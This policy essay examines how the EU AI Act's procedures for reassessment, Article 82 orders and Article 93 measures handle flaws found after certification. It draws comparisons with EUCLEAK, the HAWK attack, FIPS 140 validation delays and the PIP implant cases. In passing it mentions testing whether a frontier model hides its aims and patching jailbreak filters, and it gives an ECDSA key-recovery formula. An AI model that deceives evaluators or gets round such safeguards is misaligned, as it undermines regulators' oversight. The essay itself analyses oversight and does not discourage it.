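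Most providers of AI systems for the listed uses check their own systems, so they have no certificate that could expire. Suppose that in 2028 a company starts selling a tool that ranks emergency calls by urgency. The company follows every cited standard and signs its own declaration of conformity. In 2030, researchers show that the tool ranks heart attacks too low when the caller sounds calm, a flaw that no standard tests for. The company has to keep its declaration up to date "as appropriate", but nobody has to review the tool again by a fixed date.

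Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. What the researchers have learned doesn't trigger a new assessment, because the company hasn't changed its tool.

The rule may even discourage repairs. If the company retrains the tool to recognise calm callers, it may have to repeat the assessment, but it can keep the faulty version without doing so. Repeating the assessment has some value, since retraining can introduce new faults. For systems that keep learning after release, the Act exempts changes that the provider described in advance, but nobody can describe in much detail how to fix a fault they don't yet know about. The Commission must issue guidelines on substantial modifications and could use them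 to make urgent safety fixes easier.

### Article 82 and systems that comply but are still dangerous

A national authority that reads the researchers' paper can act without waiting for a new standard. Article 82 of the EU AI Act applies when the authority has evaluated a high-risk system and found that it complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. The authority must then require the company to remove the risk, and may set a deadline. The provider must correct every affected system it has supplied in the EU.

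The law thus treats compliance and safety as separate questions, and a harmonised standard creates a presumption only of compliance. In the example, the authority can accept that the tool complies with everything and still order the company to fix how it ranks calm callers. It doesn't have to prove that the company misapplied a standard or that the standard falls short of the Act.

The authority does have to show a real risk, and any tool that ranks emergency calls carries some risk because it will sometimes be wrong. Under EU market surveillance law, from which the Act takes its definition, the test is whether the danger goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. An occasional error might be acceptable, but a repeated failure to recognise heart attacks probably would not be, especially if the company could fix it cheaply.

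Article 82 takes away some of the certainty companies were promised when they adopted a standard, since a company that did everything the Act required may still have to pay for a redesign. But the company hasn't broken the Act, so the finding itself gives the authority no obvious ground for a fine. This arrangement is fair because the standard still protects the company from blame for the past, and callers don't have to live with a known danger until a committee has met.

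Article 82 has weaknesses as well. The Act lets anyone complain to an authority about an infringement, but a compliant system involves no infringement, so the researchers have no clear right to start the process and can only send their evidence and hope that an official acts on it. The government must inform the Commission, which decides whether the order was justified. Article 82 sets no deadline for that decision, although disputes about non-compliant systems have a six-month limit. Its wording is also milder than that of the EU's 2008 model clause for product laws, which expressly mentioned withdrawal and recall, but an order to end a risk that nobody can repair would probably have the same effect as those measures.

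Article 82 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but authorities will have little to use it on until the rules for high-risk systems start in December 2027. When one company makes both the model and the system built on it, the AI Office generally has the powers of a national authority, probably including those under Article 82.

### What the Commission can do about a model

Article 93 gives the Commission a comparable power over general-purpose models, which Article 82 doesn't cover. If an official evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level, the Commission can request that the provider reduce the risk. It can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a provider that refuses.

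The Commission can request safeguards because a model poses a risk, even if its provider has not breached the Act. A future presumption of conformity for frontier models would therefore not prevent the Commission from acting on a danger that the standard had missed. This makes a premature standard somewhat less harmful than its critics fear, though the Commission would still need better evidence to request safeguards than to ask questions.

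After consulting a board of national representatives, the AI Office can get that evidence by evaluating the model itself or appointing independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model and its source code. A scientific panel can prompt an evaluation by sending a formal alert. Before requesting any measure, the Office may hold talks with the company, and the Commission can make the company's promises binding.

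The Act sets no time limit for any of these steps. A case might take weeks if the company cooperates and the danger is easy to reproduce. A dispute over whether a model hides its aims could take much longer, because the two sides might not agree on what a test result means. The remedy depends on how the company released the model. A company can switch off a model on its own servers in minutes, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

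### Models and systems already on the market

New rules often don't apply to products already on the market. Under Article 111, the Act generally doesn't cover a high-risk system sold before the rules apply unless its design later changes significantly. That wording also seems to exempt the system from Article 82, so authorities would have to rely on consumer protection and general product safety law.

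Providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, but they get no lasting exemption. This is the better rule for a fast-moving technology, because a model's age is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. Many of these models will probably have been retired by the 2027 deadline.

### EUCLEAK

In computer security, researchers sometimes discover new attacks on products that have already been certified. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme, laboratories examine security products and government agencies certify them. In 2024 the security firm NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, an attack on chips from the German manufacturer Infineon. The flaw it exploits had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 evaluations at the highest level.

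The chips sign messages with a method called ECDSA. For each message the chip picks a new secret number *k* and computes

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *r* × *d*) mod *n*

where *h* is a fingerprint of the message, *d* is the owner's private key, *r* is a public number derived from *k*, and *n* is a fixed public number. Anybody who learns *k* for a single signature can rearrange the formula to get the key: *d* = (*s* × *k* − *h*) × *r*⁻¹ mod *n*. Infineon's software took slightly more or less time to compute *k*⁻¹ depending on the numbers involved. With a probe held close to the chip, NinjaLab could pick up those differences and recover the key. It demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey, a small device that people use to log in to their accounts, and an attacker would need to get hold of the device first.

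If each of the 80 evaluations had independently had a 5 per cent chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all of them missed it would have been 0.95⁸⁰, or under 2 per cent. So either each evaluation's chance was much lower than 5 per cent, or the evaluators kept looking in the same places. Both are plausible, since many of the products shared software and laboratories often build on earlier results.

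Some of the certified products needed new certificates. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, products certified by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, including chips that store keys in computers, met the criteria only with updated software. But a new certificate doesn't repair devices people already own. Users can't update the software on a YubiKey, so anyone who wanted to avoid the flaw had to buy a new one.

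### HAWK

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. It had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic published an attack on it in "Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude" on 28 July 2026. One researcher and the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found the attack in 60 hours for about $100,000. It effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, so a key meant to withstand 2¹²⁸ attempts would withstand only 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion times fewer.

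HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, as PostQuantum.com reported in September 2026. They could act quickly because nobody had deployed HAWK and no company held a certificate that depended on it. The designers also controlled the decision, and other experts could check the attack mathematically. Experts would rarely settle within a day whether a test for deception still works.

The competition invited attacks before adoption, as its organisers intended. Standards bodies could do the same with a test for frontier models by publishing a draft, paying outsiders to try to build unsafe models that pass it, and sending it for citation only if they fail. HAWK also shows the limit of this approach, because two years without a successful attack gave the reviewers little evidence of what a new kind of attacker would find.

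### When validation delays a security patch

A certificate can do harm if it covers only one version of a product. When US federal agencies encrypt sensitive data, they must use software that a government programme has validated against the FIPS 140 standard. If a vendor repairs a security hole, the repaired version is not validated until a laboratory and the programme's staff have checked it. Full validation has often taken more than a year. Until the check is finished, an agency must either keep using software with a known hole or break the rule by using the repaired version.

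In December 2013 the developers of OpenSSL, encryption software used across the internet, announced that a random number generator in their validated module failed whenever anyone tried to use it. The laboratories had missed the fault, and the developers decided not to repair it because changing a validated module would take too much time and money. Little harm followed, since nobody seemed to be using the generator, which experts already suspected of containing a backdoor. The same reasoning would be much more worrying if people needed the fault fixed.

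The validation programme has since created a quicker procedure for changes that repair published vulnerabilities. Any certificate for a frontier model would need a similar procedure, because developers patch the filters around a model whenever a new jailbreak appears. A certificate tied to one exact version would expire within days or give developers a reason to delay the patch.

### The PIP implants and the certifier's responsibility

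When a certificate turns out to be worthless, the people who relied on it may seek compensation from the certifier. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system. TÜV's inspectors visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never examined the implants or the business records. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received the implants.

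Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland. In *Schmitt* (C-219/15), the Court of Justice held in February 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. But once it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to find out. The Court left national law to determine when a notified body that failed in its duties had to compensate patients.

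National courts then reached different conclusions. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because nothing showed that TÜV had ignored such evidence. In another case, in February 2020, the court held that a notified body can in principle be liable to patients, and sent a health insurer's claim back to a lower court. In France, the Court of Cassation overturned a judgment that had cleared TÜV in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal found the company negligent in May 2021. The French claimants had pointed to purchasing records showing that PIP bought too little of the approved gel for the implants it made.

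*Schmitt* makes a certifier's duty depend on the evidence that reaches it, so the ruling is relevant when the science changes, even though catching PIP's fraud did not require better science. If a notified body has certified a face recognition system and a credible paper then shows that the system fails for one group of people, a court could reasonably expect the notified body to investigate. EU medical device law has become stricter since PIP and now requires surprise inspections at least once every five years. The AI Act requires periodic audits and lets the notified body run additional tests, but it doesn't require surprise inspections.

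No notified body certifies frontier models under the Act, so a person harmed by a model has no certifier to sue. Nor does any certifier have a legal duty to respond when a researcher shows that a test doesn't work.

### Correction times and release dates

Anthropic released four versions of its Mythos model between April and 9 November 2026, an average of one every two to three months. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis in "Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon" (November 2026). The table compares Anthropic's slower pace with the time each correction takes.

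| Correction | Who starts it | Time | New Mythos versions in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing the whirlpool bath citation | A member state | 12 years | About 60 |
| Restricting the toy citation | A member state | 20 months | 8 or 9 |
| Expiry of a certificate for a listed use | Nobody, as it is automatic | Up to 4 years | About 20 |
| Commission's decision on a disputed national measure | A national authority | Up to 6 months | 2 or 3 |
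| Common specifications | The Commission | No limit set | Unknown |
| New assessment after a substantial modification | The provider, by changing the system | Depends on the provider | Unknown |
| Order under Article 82 | A national authority | Set by the authority | Possibly none |
| Measures under Article 93 | The Commission | No limit set | Possibly none |
| Withdrawing HAWK | Its designers | 1 day | None |

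A new version isn't always a very different model, so these counts exaggerate how quickly a standard becomes useless. But they show that the procedures for correcting a standard are too slow to protect anyone from a particular frontier model. Even at the speed of the toy case, the company would probably have replaced the model before the Commission removed the presumption.

Orders against a single product can be much quicker, and developers can be quicker still, restricting a model the same day they learn of a fault. Official powers therefore matter most when a developer denies there is a problem. In that case, the Commission needs its own evaluation before it can require new safeguards under Article 93, and the AI Office has only a small unit to carry it out.
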